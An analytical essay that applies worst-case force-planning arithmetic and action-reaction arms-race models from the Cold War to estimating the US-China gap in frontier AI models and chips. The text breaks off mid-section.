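American analysts overestimated Soviet forces in some years and underestimated them in others, and planners could not tell beforehand which mistake the current estimate contained. One answer is to plan for a larger enemy force than the best estimate. The intelligence officers Garthoff describes feared underestimating Soviet forces far more than overestimating them, and simple arithmetic supports erring on the high side. The main objection is that the rival may see the extra weapons and build more of its own.

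### The arithmetic of insurance

A planner who must fix the size of a force before knowing the size of the threat faces the same problem as a shopkeeper deciding how many newspapers to order. Each weapon too few costs Cu, and each weapon too many costs Co. If P is the chance that the force is already big enough, one more weapon saves Cu × (1 − P) on average and wastes Co × P, so it is worth buying as long as the saving exceeds the waste. The two are equal when P = Cu/(Cu + Co), so the cheapest plan is a force large enough to meet the threat with that probability.

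If being one weapon short does nine times as much harm as having one too many, the planner should prepare for the 90th percentile, a threat that the real one has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Suppose the planner needs one weapon for each enemy missile, and the estimate of the rival's force is lognormal with a median of 100 missiles. If the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.3, there are about two chances in three that the rival has between 74 and 135 missiles. If it is 0.8, the same chance covers everything from 45 to 223. The 90th percentile is 100 × e^(1.28 × spread), so the planner needs 147 weapons in the first case and 279 in the second.

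| Cost of a missing weapon against a surplus one | Share of threats covered | Force needed, spread 0.3 | Force needed, spread 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 122 | 172 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 147 | 279 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 201 | 643 |

The median estimate of the rival's force is 100 throughout. When a shortage is treated as nine times as bad as a surplus, a planner who becomes less sure of the rival's force, without thinking it any larger, orders 132 more weapons. This happens only because a shortage is treated as worse. If the two were equally bad, uncertainty would make no difference, and if a surplus were worse, uncertainty would lower the requirement.

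Few officials doubted that having too few weapons for a nuclear war was a worse mistake than having too many. In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that planners had to be conservative about an attacker's intentions as well as its capabilities. He believed that the Soviet Union was not trying to gain a first-strike capability, but called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its power to retaliate whatever Moscow intended. American forces on alert then carried more than 2,200 weapons. By his figures, delivering 400 of them on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

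The rule is much less useful for choosing a number. Nobody could say whether a missing missile was nine or 99 times as bad as a surplus one, and with a spread of 0.8 the answer is 279 at the first ratio and 643 at the second. A planner who puts no limit on the value of national survival sets Cu at infinity, and then no force is large enough.

The rule also assumes that planners add the margin once. The New York Review of Books article that attacked Wohlstetter's figures blamed pessimistic officials for treating worst-case predictions as probable ones. If an intelligence office reports its 90th percentile as a best estimate, and a planner then adds the same margin again, the requirement rises from 147 to 216 with the narrow spread and from 279 to 777 with the wide one. Because each office adds only one margin, both may miss this compounded conservatism.

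A hedge can be sensible when a government adopts it and still prove unnecessary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives the wartime atomic bomb project as an example. The scientists who pressed for it feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. The article concludes that the scientists were nevertheless right to go ahead, given how little they knew. It adds that Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, without which Moscow could not have built its own bomb so quickly. The hedge against Germany therefore helped a different rival, which the scientists could hardly have foreseen in 1942.

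### A rival that responds

The arithmetic assumes that the rival's force, like tomorrow's demand for newspapers, is unknown but does not depend on how much one buys. Garthoff thinks American intelligence made this mistake for most of the Cold War. Analysts took the Soviet threat as "given". With rare exceptions, they did not consider that Soviet forces might partly be a reaction to American ones, or that their own estimates could enlarge the threat by leading Washington to buy more weapons. He attributes this partly to their habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

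Later in the San Francisco speech, McNamara himself argued that a build-up on either side, or even the prospect of one, sets off a reaction on the other, and that this process drives an arms race. He said that in 1961 the United States had enlarged its Minuteman and Polaris forces to insure against a Soviet build-up that was then only a possibility, and that with better information about Soviet plans it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He thought the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a response to the American one. Earlier in the speech he had told his audience to plan for the worst plausible case, and he ended it by announcing a light missile defence against China.

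If each side sets its forces in response to the other's, then x = a + b·y and y = a + b·x, where x and y are the two sides' forces, a is the force each side would want if the other had none, and b is the number of weapons it adds for each one the rival has. The buildup stops when both equations hold, at x = y = a/(1 − b). With b = 0.4, each side ends with about 1.7a.

Suppose neither side can see the other's force clearly, so each plans against the 90th percentile. With the narrow spread, both multiply the rival's force by 1.47, and b becomes 0.59. With the wide spread, they multiply it by 2.79, and b becomes 1.12. In the table, both sides start at 100, and each responds in turn to the force it last saw.

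| | Best estimate (b = 0.4) | 90th percentile, narrow spread | 90th percentile, wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 140 | 159 | 212 |
| After two rounds | 156 | 193 | 336 |
| After three rounds | 162 | 214 | 475 |
| Where it settles | 167 | 243 | No limit |

The race settles at about 2.4a with the narrow spread, but with the wide spread each round of building is larger than the last, without limit. The race stops settling once the multiplied b reaches 1, which at these costs happens at a spread of about 0.7. It can grow without limit even if neither side wants superiority or believes that the other is probably building that much.

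At these values, the arms race grows without limit only if both sides plan for the worst case. If one side uses the multiplier of 2.79 and the other plans on its best estimate, their forces settle at about 3.8a and 2.5a. Garthoff writes that the evidence on Soviet intelligence is still inadequate, but that the available evidence suggests Moscow considerably exaggerated Western capabilities and readiness to start a war.

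A planner who expects the rival to respond can account for this in the insurance rule by raising the cost of a surplus weapon. If the response raises that cost from one unit to three, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 3:1, and the planner should buy 122 weapons with the narrow spread or 172 with the wide one. Both figures still exceed the best estimate, but the wide-spread figure is over a hundred lower than before.

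### Weapons that make the reaction stronger

The size of b depends on what the weapons are for and how easily the enemy can destroy them. In the earlier example of a retaliatory force, b was 0.5 for American weapons in the open and 0.1 for weapons in silos. When b is 0.1, the forces settle below 1.4a even with a multiplier of 2.79. A planner who wants two missiles for every enemy launcher has b = 2, and that race has no limit even if both sides know each other's forces exactly.

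*Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974) describes a similar argument that American naval analysts made in 1957 and 1960. They thought that retaliating against cities required at most 1,000 megatons, while attacking Soviet strategic forces required at least 10,000. By 1960 they held that planning to attack those forces would guarantee an unstable arms race, because it tied American requirements to the enemy's. Wohlstetter found this conclusion strange, since nobody proposed to stop a tank race by aiming the tanks only at villages. He also noted that the analysis suited the Navy, whose first missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities.

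George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1965, applied the argument to the weapons that Washington and Moscow were considering in 1969. His *Scientific American* article "The Dynamics of the Arms Race" (1969) warned that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. In *Time*'s "The ABM", he argued that deploying missile defences and MIRVs at the same time would destabilise the balance.

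The equations help to explain why. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile, so a country that only wants to retaliate never needs more than one extra missile for each one the enemy has. A missile with ten warheads, aimed two to a silo, can threaten five silos, so b can be as high as 5. MIRVs and missile defences also increase uncertainty, because a satellite photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries, and nobody can be sure before a war how well interceptors will work.

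Time's *Kissinger* quotes Rathjens as saying that the two countries then had a better chance than they were likely to have again to "avoid or at least moderate another spiral".

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones.

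Submarine missiles of the 1960s came close to solving the dilemma. The enemy could not find them, and they were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so a country could buy them for retaliation without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. MIRVs made the dilemma worse, because the same warheads that would overwhelm a missile defence could, with enough accuracy, destroy missiles in their silos. When McNamara reported Soviet fears of an American first strike in 1966, he added that American planning should take those fears into account.

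Jervis had earlier contrasted two accounts of how conflicts begin. In one, a fearful state arms, its fearful rival arms in reply, and both would have been safer with restraint. In the other, an aggressive state takes its rival's restraint for weakness and presses harder. The same policy can be right in one case and disastrous in the other, yet a growing arsenal may look the same from outside in both. A planner told to assume the worst about intentions will always assume the rival is aggressive, and so will never see a reason to hold back.

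### What the equations leave out

The equations simplify a theory that Lewis Richardson, a British mathematician, put forward between the world wars. He related how fast one side's defence budget grew to how much the other side spent. Wohlstetter objected that such models assume governments respond only to each other's weapons. Governments also respond to political events, such as the Korean War, have aims besides defending their own territory, and have limited money and other uses for it. Their armed services and ministries make the response to a rival "muffled, lagged and very complex".

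Worst-case planning without a budget limit can produce absurd results. Wohlstetter's example was a 1958 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group. The study supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might drive the West to build half a million missiles to destroy the Soviet ones. Wohlstetter wrote that, at the going price, half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, and that any government would have stopped building long before that.

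A high estimate can discourage a build-up. McNamara refused to build a thick missile defence of American cities chiefly because Moscow could add enough missiles to defeat it. In the early 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defences because its experts underestimated how soon ICBMs would appear and how important hydrogen bombs would be. More accurate estimates might have made the programme look futile.

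A rival's reaction can also make the planner's task easier. In the 1966 memorandum, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to protect its missiles by spreading its warheads over more launchers, defending its silos or making missiles mobile. All of these cost money, so within a given budget Moscow would have less missile payload to threaten American forces. He thought American planning could deny Moscow any cheap way to both protect its deterrent and limit the damage from an American attack.

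Wohlstetter's main evidence was that the United States had not been racing. In constant 1974 dollars, its annual budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in three of the years from 1956 to 1961 but was $6.77 billion in 1974. The area that American weapons could devastate had halved since 1960. Soviet strategic spending meanwhile rose steadily, roughly in line with national product, and Wohlstetter concluded that two countries moving in opposite directions were hardly in a race. He also cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that better weapons let a government redirect its arms budget instead of enlarging it.

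His figures refute the version of the theory in which spending keeps accelerating, but they are weaker evidence against the version in which the forces settle. Spending is a yearly flow, while x and y are stocks of weapons. In a race that settles, each side buys heavily for a few years and then pays mainly for upkeep, which is roughly what happened to American missile forces after the early 1960s. Part of the fall in spending also came from scrapping air defences, whose aircraft and missile launchers dropped from more than 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. Those defences had been built against bombers, and Moscow had put its money into missiles, so this part of the fall was a response to Soviet choices.

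### The Soviet build-up after 1961 as a test

The timing of the Soviet build-up supports McNamara. Garthoff counts 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers added by the United States from 1963 to 1967, and 1,050 added by the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1972. A lag of about five years is plausible for a government that had to design new missiles and dig silos. Moscow also had a strong motive. It had withdrawn its missiles from Cuba in October 1962, in a crisis that Garthoff traces to Soviet strategic weakness, and the American programme already under way was about to worsen that weakness.

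In 1966 McNamara took the Soviet deployment of the small SS-11 missile in separate, hardened silos as a sign that Moscow wanted to protect its forces from an American first strike. A country planning to strike first would have had less reason to pay for hardened silos.

But a simple reaction to American forces does not explain why the Soviet build-up went so far. The number of American launchers stopped growing in 1967. Soviet ICBMs passed the American total two years later and kept increasing to 1,601. About 310 of these replaced older, shorter-range missiles and were meant mainly for targets around the edges of Europe and Asia, so American ICBMs do little to explain them. By then the Soviet Union was also technically ready to build missiles in quantity, whatever the United States did.

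The American side of the exchange fits the equations worst. Soviet ICBM launchers rose by about 1,390 between 1965 and 1975. With b at 0.4, and no allowance for uncertainty, the United States should have added roughly 560 launchers, but it added none beyond those it had already planned. One reason may be that its plans already allowed for much of the Soviet growth. In 1961 McNamara's staff had sized the force against as many as 1,100 Soviet missiles in silos. The United States was also putting its money into warheads, which the equations do not count. In 1980 it had 9,200 warheads and the Soviet Union had 6,000.

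In 1966, American analysts assumed that Moscow would avoid a build-up large enough to make Washington outbuild it. They forecast 800 to 1,100 Soviet launchers by mid-1971, at least 200 too few. A rival may react by building more or by holding back, so analysts who know that it will react still can't tell which it will do.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) complains that critics have used the action-reaction theory against American weapons programmes since the early 1960s, and that few of them have looked carefully at the history. Other defenders of those programmes hold that the United States was the one reacting. That is true of the missile gap years, but the Soviet missiles it was reacting to did not exist. The record shows at most that American preparations for the worst case gave Moscow a reason to build sooner and to protect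 what it built. We don't know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have had without them.

### How the 1972 agreements narrowed the uncertainty

If uncertainty raises force requirements, better information can lower them without either side scrapping a weapon. In the insurance example, cutting the spread from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the requirement from 279 to 147, while the rival's probable force stays at 100. If both sides cut the spread this much, an arms race that would have grown without limit settles at about 2.4a.

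The agreements of May 1972 were a partial attempt at this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles, with ICBM launchers held at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The two governments chose to count launchers, including those under construction, because satellites could see them. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of verification, or to deliberately conceal forces from them. Wohlstetter, a critic of arms race theory, accepted that the agreements would have been infeasible without such precise surveillance.

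Satellites alone had already made short-term forecasts accurate. The agreement added a limit on what Moscow could start next. Garthoff reports that the 1970 estimate offered three possible future Soviet forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 ICBM launchers, a range he calls too broad to be of much use. After 1972, a planner who had been preparing for the top of that range could plan against about 480 fewer launchers.

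The change in missile defence was much larger. In the late 1960s the agencies said that the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 defensive launchers. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with 100 launchers. A planner who wants 200 warheads to arrive, and cautiously assumes that every interceptor stops one, then needs 300 warheads instead of 7,200.

Critics of the Interim Agreement pointed out that it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers and much more missile payload than the United States. Its defenders compared those levels with what Moscow might have built in five years without an agreement. The benefit they claimed therefore depended on forecasts of Soviet building, which had been poor for most of the 1960s.

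American warhead requirements did not fall when an agreement removed the threat from the Soviet defences that had justified them. The United States went on converting its submarines to carry Poseidon, which was already entering service by 1972, and planners had found other targets for the warheads.

The Interim Agreement also left the number of warheads on each missile unlimited. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a later essay in Time, explains why limiting launchers had once seemed enough. An attacker would probably want to aim two warheads at each target, so equal forces protected both sides if they were large enough that overwhelming them would take a violation too big to hide. If each side had 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker would need another 1,000 to aim two warheads at every silo, and could not build that many in secret. With ten warheads on each missile, it would need only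 200 of its permitted missiles.

Planners' uncertainty then shifted to what satellites could not count, such as the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which American analysts exaggerated when they feared a window of vulnerability. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, dealt with uncertainty about warhead numbers by counting every missile of a type tested with several warheads as if it carried them, but it could not resolve uncertainty about accuracy this way.

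Smaller forces would have needed closer inspection. One hundred hidden launchers would add about 6 per cent to a force of 1,600 but 50 per cent to a force of 200. Wohlstetter recalled that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, had suggested that inspection might have to double each time the forces halved.

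## What the United States and China can know about each other's AI, 2017–2026

Satellites allowed American analysts to count Soviet launchers, but the accuracy of the missiles was much harder to judge. With artificial intelligence (AI), quality is often easier to judge than quantity. An American laboratory can download a leading Chinese AI model and test it, but it can only estimate how many advanced chips China has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often miss their target.

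Analysts usually express the difference between US and Chinese AI as a capability lag, the number of months by which one country's or group's best models trail another's on a stated measure. They compare frontier models, the most capable at a given date.

China's broad aims are public. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes a 2017 national plan that directed state money towards particular AI capabilities and ordered civilian and military researchers to share their results. Outsiders have to work out how far the plan has succeeded.

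### Models that anyone can test

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run them. Testers elsewhere can therefore give a Chinese model the same questions as an American one without its developer's help. Most of the best American models are closed, so a Chinese tester can send them questions over the internet but sees only the answers.

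Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers compared the best open-weight model with earlier models and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

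The estimated lag depends on how strictly the researchers define catching up. Since the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

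The difference in points averaged 8, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI gained about that many points between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later. The same data therefore give a lag of four or six months, or of more than eight if the lag is measured by how long OpenAI took to make that gain.

Another difficulty is that companies release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier advances in steps. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 at 153.5. The lag is eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 therefore prefers to fit smooth curves to the scores and measure the time between the curves.

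Several other groups have measured the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a similar look-back method to a different public index. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes two results from autumn 2026.

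| Measured by | Models that trail | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI, since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own set of benchmarks | About 8 |
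| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |

All of these measures put Chinese or open-weight models behind by an average of three to eight months. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. The estimates differ because they use different tests, models and definitions of a lag.

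Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's estimate of four months would become seven or eight, close to CAISI's figure. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because CAISI tested a single model and used its own set of benchmarks.

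Private tests can also underestimate Chinese models. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly hosted copy may perform worse than the original.

DeepSeek estimated a smaller gap than the American government did. When it released V4, the company acknowledged a gap of roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put the gap at eight months, although V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. Both parties had an interest in the result, but outsiders can check both figures because the weights are public.

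AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. In earlier internal tests, AISI had found open-weight models six to ten months behind, so the lag had shortened.

The gap in ability may nevertheless have widened. In April 2026 two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These results concern hacking and do not show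 how the models rank in mathematics or biology, let alone which country has the stronger armed forces.

Remler argues that analysts should ask what Chinese models can do, not only how far behind they are, because a model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better. On 29 October 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users could not have learned that they were at risk from the estimate that the model was six to seven months behind.

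Testing an open-weight model is fairly easy, but the US government has published few results. According to Remler, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had issued only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, after delays of weeks or months.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a model and more to run it for users. To estimate how many chips China can use, an analyst adds up those that Chinese factories make, those that companies import legally or smuggle in, and those that they rent in foreign data centres.

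Each part of an estimate of Chinese chip production has its own error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories process 10,000 silicon wafers a month, with 60 AI chips on each. If 30 per cent of the chips work, the factories produce 180,000 working chips a month, and if 60 per cent work, they produce 360,000. An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong by a factor of two, because the factories keep the percentage of working chips secret.

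Official records of chip sales can overstate or understate how many chips Chinese companies can use. According to The Cipher Brief, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips from the American designer Nvidia, but no chips had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers. Counting export approvals would therefore have produced too high a total, while counting only legal deliveries would have missed smuggled and rented chips.

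Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that Chinese companies had trained some of their models on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips in illicit data centres. On the podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he also mentioned reports that the companies were renting computing power in places such as Malaysia.

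Electricity provides a separate check, since a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites and analysts can estimate its power supply from its substations and cooling equipment. A site supplied with 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. This is an upper limit, because the building may be half empty or full of older chips that do much less work for the same power.

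National power supply is an even weaker guide. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on the same podcast that China was bringing seven to eight times as much energy online as the United States. But he thought computing power was China's main constraint, citing complaints by the heads of Chinese AI companies and the trouble Z.ai and Moonshot had meeting demand for their newest models. Chinese companies are also adapting to domestic chips. Remler notes that Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, is compatible with Huawei chips.

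Analysts can also estimate how much computing went into training a particular model. They usually multiply the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported about 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the same as Epoch's published estimate. Developers seldom publish these details for closed models, so Epoch has no figure for most of the recent American ones.

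| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation (10²⁴ operations) | Epoch's confidence in that figure | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | 3.3 | Confident | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, US | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
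| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind, US | November 2025 | No estimate | | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

By these estimates, training Grok 4 took more than 80 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, but the two models scored about the same. The figure for Grok is speculative, and Kimi came out half a year later, when developers everywhere had better methods. Even so, an analyst who predicted the quality of Chinese models from the number of Chinese chips would have expected much weaker models. The number of chips matters more for how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many users they can serve.

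### Unreleased models and training methods

Every measurement of the lag compares released models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than measured. Epoch AI points out that American companies also hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic, for example, initially withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking ability.

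The effect depends on which side waits longer to release its models. If American companies keep a new model to themselves for A months and Chinese companies for C months, the real lag between the models that exist is the measured lag plus A minus C. With a measured lag of four months, the real lag is six months if American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, and two months if the waiting times are reversed. Outsiders can rarely observe either waiting time.

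Training methods are another source of doubt, because Chinese developers may owe part of their progress to distillation, in which they train their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Chhabra estimated on the Freeman Spogli podcast that the United States was six to nine months ahead, and that the lead might be closer to 18 months without distillation. Sasha Baker, who holds the equivalent post at OpenAI, put the lead at about six months. She said China had many very talented researchers and would have very capable models even without distillation.

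The 18-month figure is for a world without distillation, so nobody can check it directly. Baker said each company could see distillation only on its own platform. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, and Anthropic has campaigned to keep American chip export controls, so it benefits if officials believe the Chinese depend on American technology. The companies' estimates of the present lag are more credible because they fall within the range independent testers have found.

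### An inflated budget and an unexpected model

In the years before 2024, people in Washington often claimed that China was catching up with the United States in military AI or pulling ahead. In McBrien, Bresnick and Patja's *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (2024), a podcast interview, Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recalls asking officials and people in industry for their evidence and never being quite satisfied with the answers. He found that many of the claims relied on Chinese government and military spending, which is a poor guide to progress.

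The spending figures were also doubtful. Some years earlier, he recalled, people in Washington had been quoting a figure of $100 billion a year for Chinese spending on AI without giving a source. CSET's researchers looked into it and estimated something much closer to $10 billion.

The best-known error in the other direction became clear in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, only four months earlier, and many Americans had assumed that a Chinese company would need much longer to build one. According to a summary in Epoch AI's list, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

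There is a good argument that observers could have predicted R1. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, and anyone could test it. Epoch's index gives V3 a score of 133, compared with 129 for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released that November. DeepSeek was therefore already level with a leading American company on non-reasoning models, and a reasoning model was the obvious next step. The delay also fits the later statistics, in which Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months.

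But four months was at the fast end of that range and much shorter than earlier delays. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on the WeirdML benchmark, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A careful forecaster in late 2024 might have expected a Chinese reasoning model during 2025 but had less reason to expect it in January. So the surprise came partly from ignoring V3 and partly from real uncertainty about timing.

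The event may also have mattered less than it seemed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they thought that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from mid-2026, could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich.

DeepSeek's public weights and published details do not show which chips the company used or how many more it owned, though outsiders can estimate from the details how much computation a model needed. In 2025 a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had built its technology at least partly on American chips that the US government had barred from sale to China, according to The Cipher Brief.

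### How Chinese military writers see the gap

Military use is the hardest part of a country's AI to observe. Outsiders cannot test a targeting system the way they can test a published language model, and armed forces keep the results of their own tests secret. Bresnick therefore studied what Chinese defence specialists write for one another. He searched a large Chinese database for articles on AI and warfare published between January 2020 and December 2022, found about 250, and read about 130 of them closely. Most appeared in journals run by the Chinese armed forces, universities tied to them or state-owned arms companies.

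Their authors generally thought that China was behind the United States in military AI, and some thought that the gap was growing. They gave practical reasons:

- China has not fought a war for about 40 years, so it has little combat data for training AI systems, and exercises are a poor substitute.
- Some military records exist only on paper, some have the wrong labels, and units do not share data well.
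- The United States has better sensors and long experience with drones and satellites.
- China may lack the computing power to analyse battlefield data quickly enough.

They also worried that soldiers would not trust the systems, that hackers might tamper with them, and that an unreliable system could accidentally start or widen a war. They were optimistic about the longer term and hoped AI would let China leap ahead of the United States, a prospect they often called "overtaking on the curve".

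This is better evidence than a spending estimate, because the authors know their own armed forces and were writing for colleagues. But specialists who want more money for data and sensors have a reason to dwell on Chinese weaknesses, just as American specialists have a reason to dwell on Chinese strengths. Few of the authors could have known about every secret programme. The articles are also old for this subject. The last came out at the end of 2022, about a month after the release of ChatGPT, so they are not evidence of what Chinese officers think of DeepSeek or Kimi.

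Bresnick noticed that Americans worried that China was catching up, while the Chinese writers worried that it was still behind and perhaps falling further back. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he wrote that it was "impossible to know which country is ahead" in fielding military AI, or in which uses it leads. He thought that dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of technically skilled personnel and centralised decision-making would hold China back.

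### What American officials said in 2026

The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said that it aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. The first statement is about China's present strength, which is consistent with an American lead, and the second is about its intentions. Neither is a forecast that China will succeed, although a hasty reader could mistake the two together for one.

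In August Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spoke about AI at an event held by the news site Breitbart in Washington. According to *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, he said that China might overtake the United States in the technology race. His directly quoted words, translated into Russian, are more conditional. In them he warned that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if the United States did not lead in this field.

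Other American officials stressed that the United States was ahead. In May, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments could hold useful talks on AI "because we are in the lead". Bessent and Michael could both be right, since a country can be ahead and still be overtaken. Bessent was justifying negotiations with China, while Michael was arguing for moving faster.

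The measured lags of 2026 support Bessent on language models, but they are much weaker evidence about armed forces. The Cipher Brief reports that militaries take years to turn a new AI model into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and has better operational data. By that standard, a three-month lead could quickly disappear. But the Chinese writers in Bresnick's study considered data one of China's main weaknesses.

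China's intentions can also be read in more than one way. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This judgment is compatible with the threat assessment, because a government can want to lead the world in AI products, factories and weapons without racing to build superintelligence.

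## How uncertainty about rival AI raises requirements, and the comparison with the missile gap

Most published measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models three to eight months behind the best American ones. These measurements do not establish how long a lead the United States needs. A planner who wants to be sure of a lead has to allow for error in the measurements, and a large enough allowance can make a comfortable lead look too short.

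### How an uncertain lead becomes a gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner wants to be 90 percent sure that the United States is at least 3 months ahead of China, and that the best estimate of the lead is 6 months. If errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s months, there is a 10 percent chance that the true lead is shorter than 6 − 1.28s months.

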